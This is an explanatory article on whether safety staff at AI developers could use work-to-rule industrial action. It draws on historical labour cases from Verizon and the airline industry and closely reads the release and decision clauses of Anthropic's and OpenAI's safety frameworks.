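# Work-to-rule by safety staff at AI developers

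## What is work-to-rule, and what is an AI developer's safety framework?

Work-to-rule is a form of industrial action in which employees do exactly what the rules require and nothing more, so that work slows although nobody walks out. Postal workers and railway crews have used it. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, generally called safety frameworks, for handling the severe risks those models pose, and they employ safety staff to carry them out. Could those staff slow a release, or expose a bad rule, just by doing everything the framework requires?

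Suppose a manager asks a tester to sign off a new version of a model on Friday. The company's framework requires a full round of tests for dangerous abilities when a version is materially better than the last one, and a full round would take until the following Friday. The team usually reruns a few of the tests, carries over the old results for the rest, and signs. A tester who runs the full round instead breaks no rule but delays the sign-off by a week. This is a work-to-rule if the whole team does it for every model until management makes a concession, but not if one person does it once out of conscience.

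### Work-to-rule and the actions near it

In British law, a strike requires a complete and concerted cessation of work, according to Cabrelli's *Employment Law in Context* (2020), so a go-slow, an overtime ban or a work-to-rule does not qualify. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes in Britain, classes these milder forms as "action short of a strike" in its guidance *The law on industrial action*. Acas advises that such action does not usually break the contract, but the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, describes all industrial action as a breach of contract that the law excuses in certain circumstances.

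In a go-slow, people deliberately work below their normal pace. For example, a tester on a go-slow takes four days over a two-day test, while a tester working to rule finishes it in two days and then runs the three other tests that the team normally skips. Both may take the same time overall, but only the second tester can cite a text that required the extra time. Americans often call both a "slowdown". An overtime ban is narrower, because workers refuse only to work extra hours.

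Malicious compliance is harder to separate from a work-to-rule. It means carrying out an instruction exactly while knowing, and usually hoping, that the result will be bad for whoever gave it. One employee can do it over any instruction, whereas a work-to-rule is collective and normally has a demand attached. Definitions of work-to-rule differ on how much the motive matters. The encyclopedia entry *industrial action* includes it, defining a work-to-rule as an "officious and punctilious" observance of the rules, meant to inconvenience management. *Managing industrial action*, an NHS Employers guide for health-service managers, describes staff following the regulations meticulously, with a slowdown as a possible result. Two testers could put in the same extra week, one to press a demand and the other because they believe the model needs it, and the release log would look the same. The neutral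 term for what both do is literal compliance, which means following the wording of a rule exactly, including the parts that people normally skip or read loosely.

The NHS Employers guide also uses the term for two different practices. Staff may do no more than their contract requires, going home when their hours are up and declining optional duties. Or they may apply the employer's own safety rules and other regulations in full. Acas mentions only the contract version and gives refusing overtime as its example. On that description, a work-to-rule is nearly the same as an overtime ban. Office and technical staff can use either version, as can manual workers. About 500 computer staff in Irish local authorities began a work-to-rule in January 2026 over workload, staffing levels and lack of recognition, according to WageIndicator's *Ireland* (2026).

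Safety staff at an AI developer could try the contract version, but so could any other employee, and it would have no particular connection with safety. The rulebook version is more interesting because a safety framework is a promise that the employer wrote and published, which makes it awkward for a manager to tell staff to keep it less carefully. From here on, "work-to-rule" means the rulebook version unless the text makes clear otherwise.

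### The developers and their frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their safety staff test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, build safeguards, write risk assessments or administer the company's safety framework. One employee might spend a month testing whether a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while another builds a filter to block such requests.

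METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have since joined them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies by December 2025: the three above, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template with sample wording for a hypothetical developer and placeholders for the company to fill in.

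Most safety frameworks centre on a promise that the company will put certain protections in place before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. The capability threshold is the point at which the promise takes effect. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it can give meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR breaks the frameworks down into nine elements, though not every framework includes all nine.

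| Element | What the developer undertakes | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | To protect the weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | To stop users from exploiting a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | To hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready | 9 |
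| Conditions for halting development | To stop building it in the same case | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | To test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | To test at stated points, such as before release | 9 |
| Accountability | To have people inside or outside the company oversee the policy | 12 |
| Updating the policy | To revise it from time to time | 12 |

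Some of these rows matter much more than others to anyone thinking of working to rule. Elicitation and the timing of evaluations generate a large part of a tester's work, but five of the twelve policies lack rules on elicitation and three lack rules on timing. Elicitation is also open-ended, because a tester can always try another way of drawing an ability out of a model, and nobody can prove that the last attempt was enough. The final row is to management's advantage, since all twelve companies have provided for changing their own rules.

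Literal compliance is most effective where a safety framework names a definite task, such as a test to run or a report to write. "Weigh every mailbag" is a rule of this kind. OpenAI's requirement of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm has no literal reading, because somebody has to judge what is sufficient. xAI's policy sets out procedures that the company "may utilize", which doesn't require anyone to do anything. Where a framework only sets a standard, a staff member can refuse to agree that it has been met, but that is a disagreement about judgement, and a manager can judge otherwise.

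A case similar to the Friday one occurred in February 2026, when Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits the company to running evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson, asked whether Google had published any evaluations for this update, replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the launch was safe.

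A score that more than doubles seems to be a material increase in performance, though Google's first answer has some basis, since the underlying model had not changed. Staff working to rule would have taken the stricter reading and could have quoted the sentence to support it. There is no sign that anyone at Google did, and if the additional evaluations were thorough, staff may have had little left to insist on.

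The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The obligation falls on the company, and what it means for an individual employee is a separate matter.

### From trained model to release

Taken together, the common elements imply a path from trained model to release. Companies differ in the details and some of the work overlaps, but in outline it goes like this:

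1. Researchers finish training a model, or an improved version of an old one, and pass it to the testers.
2. Testers run evaluations for the dangerous abilities that the framework covers, and try to draw out everything the model can do.
3. Safety staff compare the results with the capability thresholds and judge whether the model has crossed one.
4. If it has, engineers add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security around the weights, and testers try to break them.
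5. Safety staff write up the evidence, including whatever risk remains.
6. An executive or a committee decides whether to release the model, send it back for more work or hold it.

METR notes that testing under the policies generally may also take place during training and after release. A release gate is a step that somebody must finish or approve before the model can be released.

Safety staff do most of the testing and writing on this path, but someone more senior usually makes the final decision. This puts them in a weaker position than a train driver, who can keep the train in the station by declining to leave until the checks are complete. If a tester declines to call the evaluations complete, the executive can wait, decide on the existing evidence, or give the job to someone else. How far a framework permits the last two options depends on its wording and on who has the authority to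 interpret it.

### Two claims, and no case so far

The idea of a safety work-to-rule contains two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The exposure claim is that following the rules literally reveals which ones nobody can keep in practice, and the delay claim is that it makes releases later. In the Friday case, the manager might waive the full round of tests in writing that afternoon. The model is then released on time, and the waiver is a record that the company does not keep its rule. If the manager waits for the tests instead, the model is a week late, and people learn only that a full round takes a week. If the team had been running the full round all along, working to rule would change nothing. The tactic needs a gap between the written rules and usual practice, and outsiders seldom know how wide that gap is.

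The two claims also need different evidence. Evidence of exposure would be a rule that staff tried to follow and could not, preferably with some response from the company, such as a revision. Even then, it can be hard to judge whether a rule is impractical. Weighing an obviously light parcel wastes time, but whether another week of testing is a waste depends on what the tests would have found. Showing delay requires a comparison with the date on which the model would otherwise have come out, which is difficult to establish because releases slip for many reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson said in November 2026 that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned delays to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).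 Both statements describe choices by management, so a late model is not in itself a sign of industrial action.

As of early December 2026, no documented case of a work-to-rule by safety staff at an AI developer is known. This is hardly for lack of discontent, since more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Staff have put pressure on their companies in other ways. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes open criticism of company strategy, a petition on pacing AI development signed by more than 1,000 employees, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, whose complaints about safety practices several colleagues then endorsed while still working there.

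The nearest thing to industrial action is at Google DeepMind in London, where a union drive grew largely out of anger over military contracts. The Communication Workers Union told Fortune (2026) in May that the campaign would include "research strikes", in which employees would abstain from work on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Employees would be refusing to do part of their job, which Acas lists separately from working to rule, and their grievance concerns who uses the models more than how the company tests them. The union vote, covering about 1,200 staff, had not yet taken place when Steinhorn (2026) spoke to the organisers for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who took part in the drive before resigning, told Steinhorn that the staff have a lot of leverage, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

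## Why does following every rule slow work down, and what has the tactic won?

Most workplaces have more rules than anyone follows. Managers tend to add a rule after an accident or a complaint and seldom remove an old one, so the rulebook comes to cover every contingency, even rare ones. A rule also settles in advance who will take the blame. If a technician falls off a customer's ladder, the company can point to the rule against using customers' ladders, even if every supervisor knew that people used them. *Working to Rule*, a page by the radical union Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), describes how workers usually ignore unworkable rules to meet their quotas, with the tacit consent of the managers whose job is to enforce those rules.

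In a work-to-rule, staff stop skipping steps and using their own judgement to get work done faster. In 2003 Verizon, the largest telephone company in the United States, demanded concessions from its unions, and its technicians responded by following every rule. Labor Notes' *Working to Rule Builds Pressure from Within*, by the Verizon technician and union steward Pam Galpern, describes what they did. Every morning they spent 20 minutes on a safety check of each truck, with one technician at the controls and another watching the lights and hydraulic lifts. They didn't drive off without the signs, cones and flags that state and federal regulations require. When they ran a cable up a brick wall, they fetched a special hammer and put in a ring every 18 inches, a step they had often skipped. The union told them in a fact sheet never to use their own judgement, so they called a manager and waited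 whenever a job was slightly tricky.

The truck check takes about 4% of an eight-hour shift. The other rules add to that, and the wait for a manager can last until the manager is free.

The political scientist James C. Scott generalizes from this kind of episode in *Seeing Like a State*, a book about why grand government schemes fail. He holds that any production process depends on informal practices and improvisations that nobody could write down. The official plan leaves them out but cannot work without them, so workers can nearly halt production just by following the rules meticulously. Scott calls this missing knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word, and says people acquire it only through practice.

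Scott uses the work-to-rule as an illustration and does not test the idea against cases. It explains about half of what happened at Verizon. No manual could have covered every tricky job, so banning technicians from using their own judgement removed something the rulebook lacked. Following a rulebook with such gaps to the letter shows that it cannot run the workplace. The truck check, however, is clear and complete, and technicians skipped it because it was slow. Following that rule to the letter shows only how much time it takes, and the check may be worth the time.

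Two old stories appear in almost every account of the tactic. In the first, French law required an engine driver to make sure that each bridge was safe and to consult the crew if in doubt. Railway workers, who had no right to strike, inspected every bridge and consulted every crew, and no train ran on time. In the second, Austrian postal workers weighed every item of mail, even the obviously light ones, and by the second day unweighed mail clogged the office. Both stories illustrate the tactic well but are poor evidence, because the IWW page gives no date, name or source for either. *Bosses Hate This One Trick*, published by In These Times, places the French story in 1938, also without a source. France nationalised its railways that year and the IWW version begins "Under nationalization", so someone may have deduced the date. Neither publication records what the workers eventually won.

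### Telephones, docks, schools and factories

The Verizon unions chose to stay at work partly because the company was ready for a strike. It had lined up 30,000 managers and replacement workers and had reportedly reserved eight months' worth of hotel rooms. It had to keep paying for these preparations because a strike could still come at any moment. The unions won what Galpern calls a "defensive victory". It is hard to say how much the truck checks contributed, because the unions also picketed, lobbied legislators and bought newspaper advertisements, and Galpern gives no figure for lost output.

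Labor Notes' *Ways to Not Quite Strike* describes a case on the West Coast docks, where five workers had died on the job in the six months before contract talks. Dockworkers began obeying stop signs and the 15-mile-an-hour limit and following crane-operating protocols. Productivity "dropped dramatically", and by the end of November they had a contract with victories on their main issues. Labor Notes dates the dispute to 2003, though it appears to have happened in 2002, and again gives no measurements. In Hawaii in 2012, teachers at the state's largest high school started arriving exactly at the opening bell on Thursdays and leaving at the closing one. Within two weeks, teachers at 51 schools were doing the same. This was the contract version of the tactic, and Labor Notes doesn't say whether it won them anything.

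During the 1980s the United Auto Workers (UAW) worked to rule in factories where it thought the employer wanted a strike. At Moog, a car-parts maker in St. Louis, members voted down the company's contract and stayed on the job. Shotwell, in *Workers Will Rule When They Work to Rule*, recounts that they followed the process control instructions exactly, refused overtime and went as whole departments to argue in the boss's office. Moog withdrew all its demands for concessions and reinstated the workers it had fired. Shotwell adds that Jerry Tucker, the union official who organised the campaign, helped with five more such campaigns that decade, all successful. In These Times credits a UAW work-to-rule with a 36% raise over three years at one plant.

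Both publications favour the tactic, and neither gives production figures. All six cases they report are wins, so they may have left out failures. The Moog workers also used several tactics at once, so their win can't be credited to work-to-rule alone. When a department left its machines to argue with the boss, for example, that was a work stoppage.

Union writers have less success to report from Briggs & Stratton. In August 1993 the company reorganised its Large Engine Division in a way that changed how workers could use their seniority, and the union local called on members to work to rule and refuse overtime. The campaign ended on 23 September. The union had promised in its contract not to hold a "concerted slow down", and a district court found that the members had held one. It ordered them to work as usual while an arbitrator considered the union's complaint about the reorganisation.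 The arbitrator dismissed the complaint in March 1994. By the time the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Briggs & Stratton Corp. v. Local 232* (1994), the company was demanding damages for lost production.

### Safety checks that hold up a departure

Aviation provides better evidence, because airlines record their delays and judges have examined the records. It is also more like safety work at an AI developer, since a pilot or mechanic who finds a fault can ground the aircraft.

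In January 1968, dissatisfied controllers in the New York area founded the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO). On 3 July its president, Michael Rock, announced "Operation Air Safety", in which members would keep aircraft as far apart as their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), officially required. Rock said that FAA supervisors had been violating the standards to fit in more traffic, according to the agency's chronology, reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). On 19 July, 1,927 aircraft around New York took off or landed late, some by as much as three hours. The entry for that day in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007) attributes the jam partly to the slowdown but fundamentally to an inadequate, long-neglected system that could not handle the summer traffic.

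The controllers soon got results. The Senate Finance Committee exempted the FAA from a budget cut and appropriated an extra $15.75 million to staff its towers with 2,750 more controllers. Time magazine judged the tactics annoying but effective. From January 1969, according to another chronology entry on Get the Flick (2008), the FAA held New York-bound aircraft at their departure airports whenever it forecast delays of more than an hour. Total delays hardly fell, but aircraft spent less time circling. Later that year the agency introduced hourly quotas, described on the aviation website aiREFORM, at five crowded airports. This is probably the clearest case of exposure on record, because the FAA restricted traffic after the controllers showed that the volume was incompatible with the separation standard.

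United Airlines' pilots won a more direct reward in 2000. United had promised to seek a new contract to take effect in April, when the old one came up for amendment, but the date passed without a deal. A committee of their union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), passed word to pilots to refuse voluntary overtime and to fly by the federal regulations, the flight manual and the contract. Pilots took longer over pre-flight checklists and declined to leave with minor equipment faults. United cut 4,800 flights from its summer schedule, according to CNNfn's *UAL cancels flights* (2000), and a further 1,980 from September's, according to the Associated Press' *United Airlines Scraps More Flights* (2000).

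In July, 41.7% of United's flights arrived on time, compared with 70.3% for the ten largest US carriers together. United cancelled 7.7% of its domestic flights, against 3.2% for the group. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Issues Monthly Air Travel Consumer Report* (2000), which notes that the data do not identify causes. A union spokesman told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2000) that some pilots had refused overtime but that the union had organised nothing. He also said United had hired too few pilots.

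Judge Joan Lefkow reviewed the episode in a later case, *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Air Line Pilots Association, International et al* (2008), and found that ALPA had run a slowdown. In late August United agreed to raises of 30 to 40%, and the next day delays and cancellations fell to "near normal" levels. That timing is hard to explain without a slowdown, since a shortage of pilots would not have ended overnight.

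The gains lasted less than three years. United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and its pilots took a 40% pay cut the following year. ALPA tried the same methods again from December 2006. United logged a reason for every delay, and the share of flights that left late because of cockpit checks rose from under 3% to over 6%, roughly 45 more flights a day. The share delayed by minor equipment faults rose from 0.2% to 1.2%. This time the company refused to reopen the whole contract. It went to court after a wave of sick calls in July 2008, and Judge Lefkow granted an injunction that November. Aviation Week's *Injunction halts United Airlines' pilot strike* puts the damage at 329 cancelled flights and $8 million.

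United's mechanics had meanwhile begun their own campaign in July 2000. They normally reported 1,050 to 1,100 defects a day, but by early November they were reporting almost 1,500. Managers testified that these included torn foot rests and chipped paint, sometimes written up just before departure. Union bulletins urged members to "work safe", which the managers said everyone understood as a call to slow down. The union denied encouraging any breach of the law or the contract.

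A judge ordered a stop to the slowdown by United's mechanics on 17 November, but it got worse. Reports reached 2,037 on 22 November, and in the second half of the month 8.8% of all United flights left late for mechanical reasons, about twice the usual share. United put its losses since the order at $66 million. The numbers fell in December, after the company had given the union the names of 144 mechanics and disciplined some on its own. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Won't Bar United Mechanics' Slowdown* reported that the judge then lifted the order and refused a longer one, which he thought would "serve no useful purpose". Three appeal judges reversed that refusal in *United Air Lines, Incorporated v. International Association of Machinist and Aerospace Workers* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 2001).

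By 2019 employers knew what evidence to bring to court. American Airlines had been negotiating with its mechanics' unions since 2015. On 8 March 2019 a local union leader sent a letter calling on members to "stop all voluntary actions". The unions' joint association then disowned the letter. More aircraft were out of service at seven in the morning than in previous years, and mechanics were putting off more minor repairs. American hired an expert to run a regression, which separates the effect of one factor from those of others. The increase remained after he allowed for the weather, the age of the aircraft, the number of mechanics and the faults that pilots reported. In *American Airlines Inc v. Transport Workers Union of America, AFL-CIO* (2019), Judge John McBryde of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas accepted this as proof of a concerted slowdown.

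The unions argued that their contract permitted what the mechanics had done. McBryde replied that this made no difference under the Railway Labor Act, which governs labour relations at US railways and airlines. The Act requires both sides to avoid disrupting operations while they negotiate, so an act that each employee is free to choose becomes unlawful when employees do it together to apply pressure. A British court had ruled against a railway work-to-rule in 1972, on different grounds.

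*Final Judgment Containing Permanent Injunction* (2019), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, prohibits any "work to rule campaign" by name. It required union leaders to take all reasonable steps to bring overnight productivity back to its 2018 level, and to tell their officials not to use "work safe" as a code word. Two days later, American Airlines was demanding that the unions pay for hundreds of delays and cancellations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *American Airlines demands mechanics’ unions pay for ‘enormous financial losses’* (2019).

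The unions objected that a productivity level could endanger passengers. McBryde answered that mechanics had the judgement to know when they were putting the public at risk. He may be right, but the regression could only show that mechanics had changed their behaviour together, not whether the pace of 2018 had been safe. CBS News had broadcast interviews that February with airline mechanics who felt pressure not to report safety concerns.

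Proof of coordination used to be harder to get. In December 2000 a judge refused Delta Air Lines an injunction because the airline had not shown that the union was behind its pilots' refusal to work overtime (ABC News, *Delta Denied Pilots Injunction*, 2000). An appeals court ruled the following year that Delta should get the injunction.

### Was the work necessary?

Finding out whether a practice is worthwhile requires comparing results with and without it. Researchers tried to do this after New York police sharply reduced proactive policing, the enforcement of minor laws on officers' own initiative, in December 2014 and January 2015. Criminal Legal News quotes the original researchers calling the action a "work to rule" strike, although the officers were dropping work, unlike the Verizon technicians, who had added it.

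Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, found that complaints of burglary, felony assault and other major crimes fell by roughly 3 to 6% during the slowdown, and inferred that aggressive enforcement of minor laws provokes serious crime. Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams (2024) re-examined the data in *Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?* and disagreed. The first study had compared the slowdown with the same period a year earlier, which cannot show what would have happened if the police had worked normally. Chalfin told Omnia's *Good Cop, Bad Cop* that major crime was no different in the neighbourhoods where police had pulled back most, and that a proper analysis showed no change in crime.

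Even the corrected result is awkward for the police, who did much less of this work for several weeks without any detectable rise in major crime. This doesn't show that they could stop for good, because the slowdown was brief and people may take longer to notice that enforcement has lapsed. This caution applies even more to checks against rare disasters, because a team could skip a check for years without visible harm and still need it.

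### Five conditions for success

The campaigns that put real pressure on an employer shared most of the following features. No one has tested the list statistically, and union publications seldom record defeats, so it is only an interpretation of the cases above.

1. **People routinely bend the rules.** Without shortcuts there is nothing to withdraw. Verizon's call-centre workers had every minute of their day scheduled and supervised, so they could hardly work to rule at all. They leaned picket signs against their desks to keep management guessing.

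2. **The work is urgent.** Keeping a Boeing 707 in the air cost $10 a minute in 1968, and nobody can store a flight for later sale. A manufacturer can build up stock before negotiations begin, as Shotwell says the big American car makers did.

3. **The staff are hard to replace.** Training a radar controller took three to four years, according to *Unfriendly skies*, an account sympathetic to the controllers, and the government had hired none between 1964 and 1968. But this protection has limits. When PATCO went on strike in August 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, and President Reagan fired the strikers. The system still had 75 to 83% of its earlier capacity for airline flights, as the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System* found. United took a cheaper precaution against its pilots after 2006 and enlarged its reserve by about 30%, for some $15 million a year.

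4. **Many people take part.** One mechanic who reports every scratch merely looks slow. Among United's pilots, the number accepting voluntary extra flights fell from more than 430 a month to 83 between early 2007 and 2008. Solidarity was not the only reason. Lefkow heard evidence that pilots who accepted such flights found their names on bulletin boards and received harassing notes and telephone calls.

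5. **The employer cannot quickly change or waive the rule.** An airline has no power to suspend federal regulations, which is one reason airlines go to court. Verizon could have dropped its own requirement to keep visiting the customer whenever it liked. Labor Notes advises workers never to refuse a direct order during a work-to-rule, partly because US law generally gives no protection to a slowdown, so a lawful instruction to skip the step would have ended that part of the campaign. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, which makes this the hardest condition for their staff to meet.

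## What do the frameworks require before a release, and who decides?

How far safety staff could rely on a framework their employer wrote depends on its exact wording and on who decides what it means.

Besides release gates, these documents contain three kinds of duty. A deadline sets a date or an interval. A duty to publish requires the company to tell outsiders something, often without delaying anything. A judgment clause takes effect only when somebody at the company decides that a condition holds, and is usually marked by phrases such as "we determine" or "strong argument". Many clauses combine these types, most often as a gate whose standard is a matter of judgment. Fewer gates require a definite task than a reader might expect from the length of the frameworks.

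### Anthropic

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report sets out what the company's models can do, which protections are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. It describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The deadline is firm but does not depend on model releases, which come with separate technical documents called system cards. A team that worked through every item with complete rigour might push the report towards the six-month limit without delaying any launch.

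Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis of an individual model in two situations. One is when it publicly deploys a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis is due at deployment, which makes it the closest thing in the policy to a precondition for launching an individual model. But the policy doesn't define "significantly" by a test score, and it doesn't specify how long the analysis must be or which tests it must include.

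The other situation concerns models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company determines that such a model could pose much greater risks than those already analysed, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research, it has 30 days to publish. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when employees start using the model.

Anthropic also promises to keep its practices in line with the protections described in a Risk Report, or else to track and report noteworthy deviations. A tester who finds the company skipping one of those protections has therefore not necessarily found a breach, because the company can also keep its promise by disclosing the deviation in the next Risk Report.

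Anthropic does promise in the policy to delay in two situations. If it has built, or is about to build, a model above its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Both promises depend on facts about competitors, and Anthropic concedes in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen, so its staff can hardly work to these rules.

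The policy also lists stricter safety recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals that are "not hard commitments". One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to develop an in-house method that would find holes in the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026. If the company had missed the date, it would have had to explain this in a Risk Report, but it would not have had to delay any model.

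A threshold can come down to judgment even if it includes a number and seems like something a careful person could measure and insist on. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have to do with automation. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. The doubled rate would be 81-fold, because two years of ninefold growth multiply together.

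People with access to the same data could not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from them were low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

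On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy permits this because the company may "observe or expect" the doubling. A day earlier, Zinner notes, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had placed that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. An employee could reasonably have argued in July that the company had crossed the threshold, but the policy's wording would not have settled the question.

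Crossing the threshold also triggers few firm requirements. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for problems, and pursue ambitious security research, but the policy sets no date for these plans and does not require any release to wait for them. A Risk Report must undergo outside review if it covers a model above the threshold and the company has redacted so much that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. After the November announcement, somebody has to decide whether this review clause now applies, because, read literally, it covers models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, whereas the company declared the threshold met on the basis of models that do not exist yet.

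The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the executive who implements the policy. The RSO's listed duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions and making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If a tester and a manager disagree about whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last, the RSO can rule on it. The tester would struggle to challenge that ruling by citing the policy, because interpreting the policy is part of the RSO's job.

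Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report, and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the RSO receive both the report and the criticism, and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. They then send their decision to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to oversee the company. Neither body normally has to approve the report, but both must do so when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

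The Trust also approves the choice of outside reviewers and can demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. But reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments may arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the Trust look at the report, and that it may require this later.

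### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy, and its second version dates from April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so the clauses below are from the second version.

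Staff who apply the rules literally can use more of OpenAI's requirements than Anthropic's, because several of OpenAI's apply to individual releases. Every covered model goes through a suite of automated tests before deployment. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders. The SAG can determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

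If the model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI's framework also requires a Safeguards Report. The report should list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, describe how well the safeguards work, assess the remaining risk and note any limitations of the information. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys the model. Staff can insist on every part of the report, but the SAG judges whether the safeguards meet that standard.

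OpenAI expects testers to approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model, using its highest settings, a version that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The SAG, however, must strive to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A member who asked for deep dives in order to delay a launch would violate that requirement, even while claiming to follow the rules.

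OpenAI's most drastic clause applies when a model reaches the Critical threshold, which is above High. The company must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt can therefore end before those measures are implemented, though a separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

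In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was, the first model to receive that designation from the company, and described the safeguards such a model requires. Because the confirmation and the safeguards came out together, a literal reader could argue that the halt began and ended on the same day. A less charitable reader might say that it should have begun with the first evidence in August, but the clause applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI decides when one has.

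The newer Frontier Governance Framework adds a requirement that OpenAI decide every six months whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. The last exception could often apply if OpenAI releases models in quick succession. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and it must document why it considers the risk acceptable and what might undermine that reasoning. The framework also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. Its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the older framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries,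 or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

OpenAI is unusually clear about who decides. The SAG recommends, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The framework lets leadership decide without the SAG and gives the SAG no ability to "filibuster", so the group cannot stall a launch by withholding a report.

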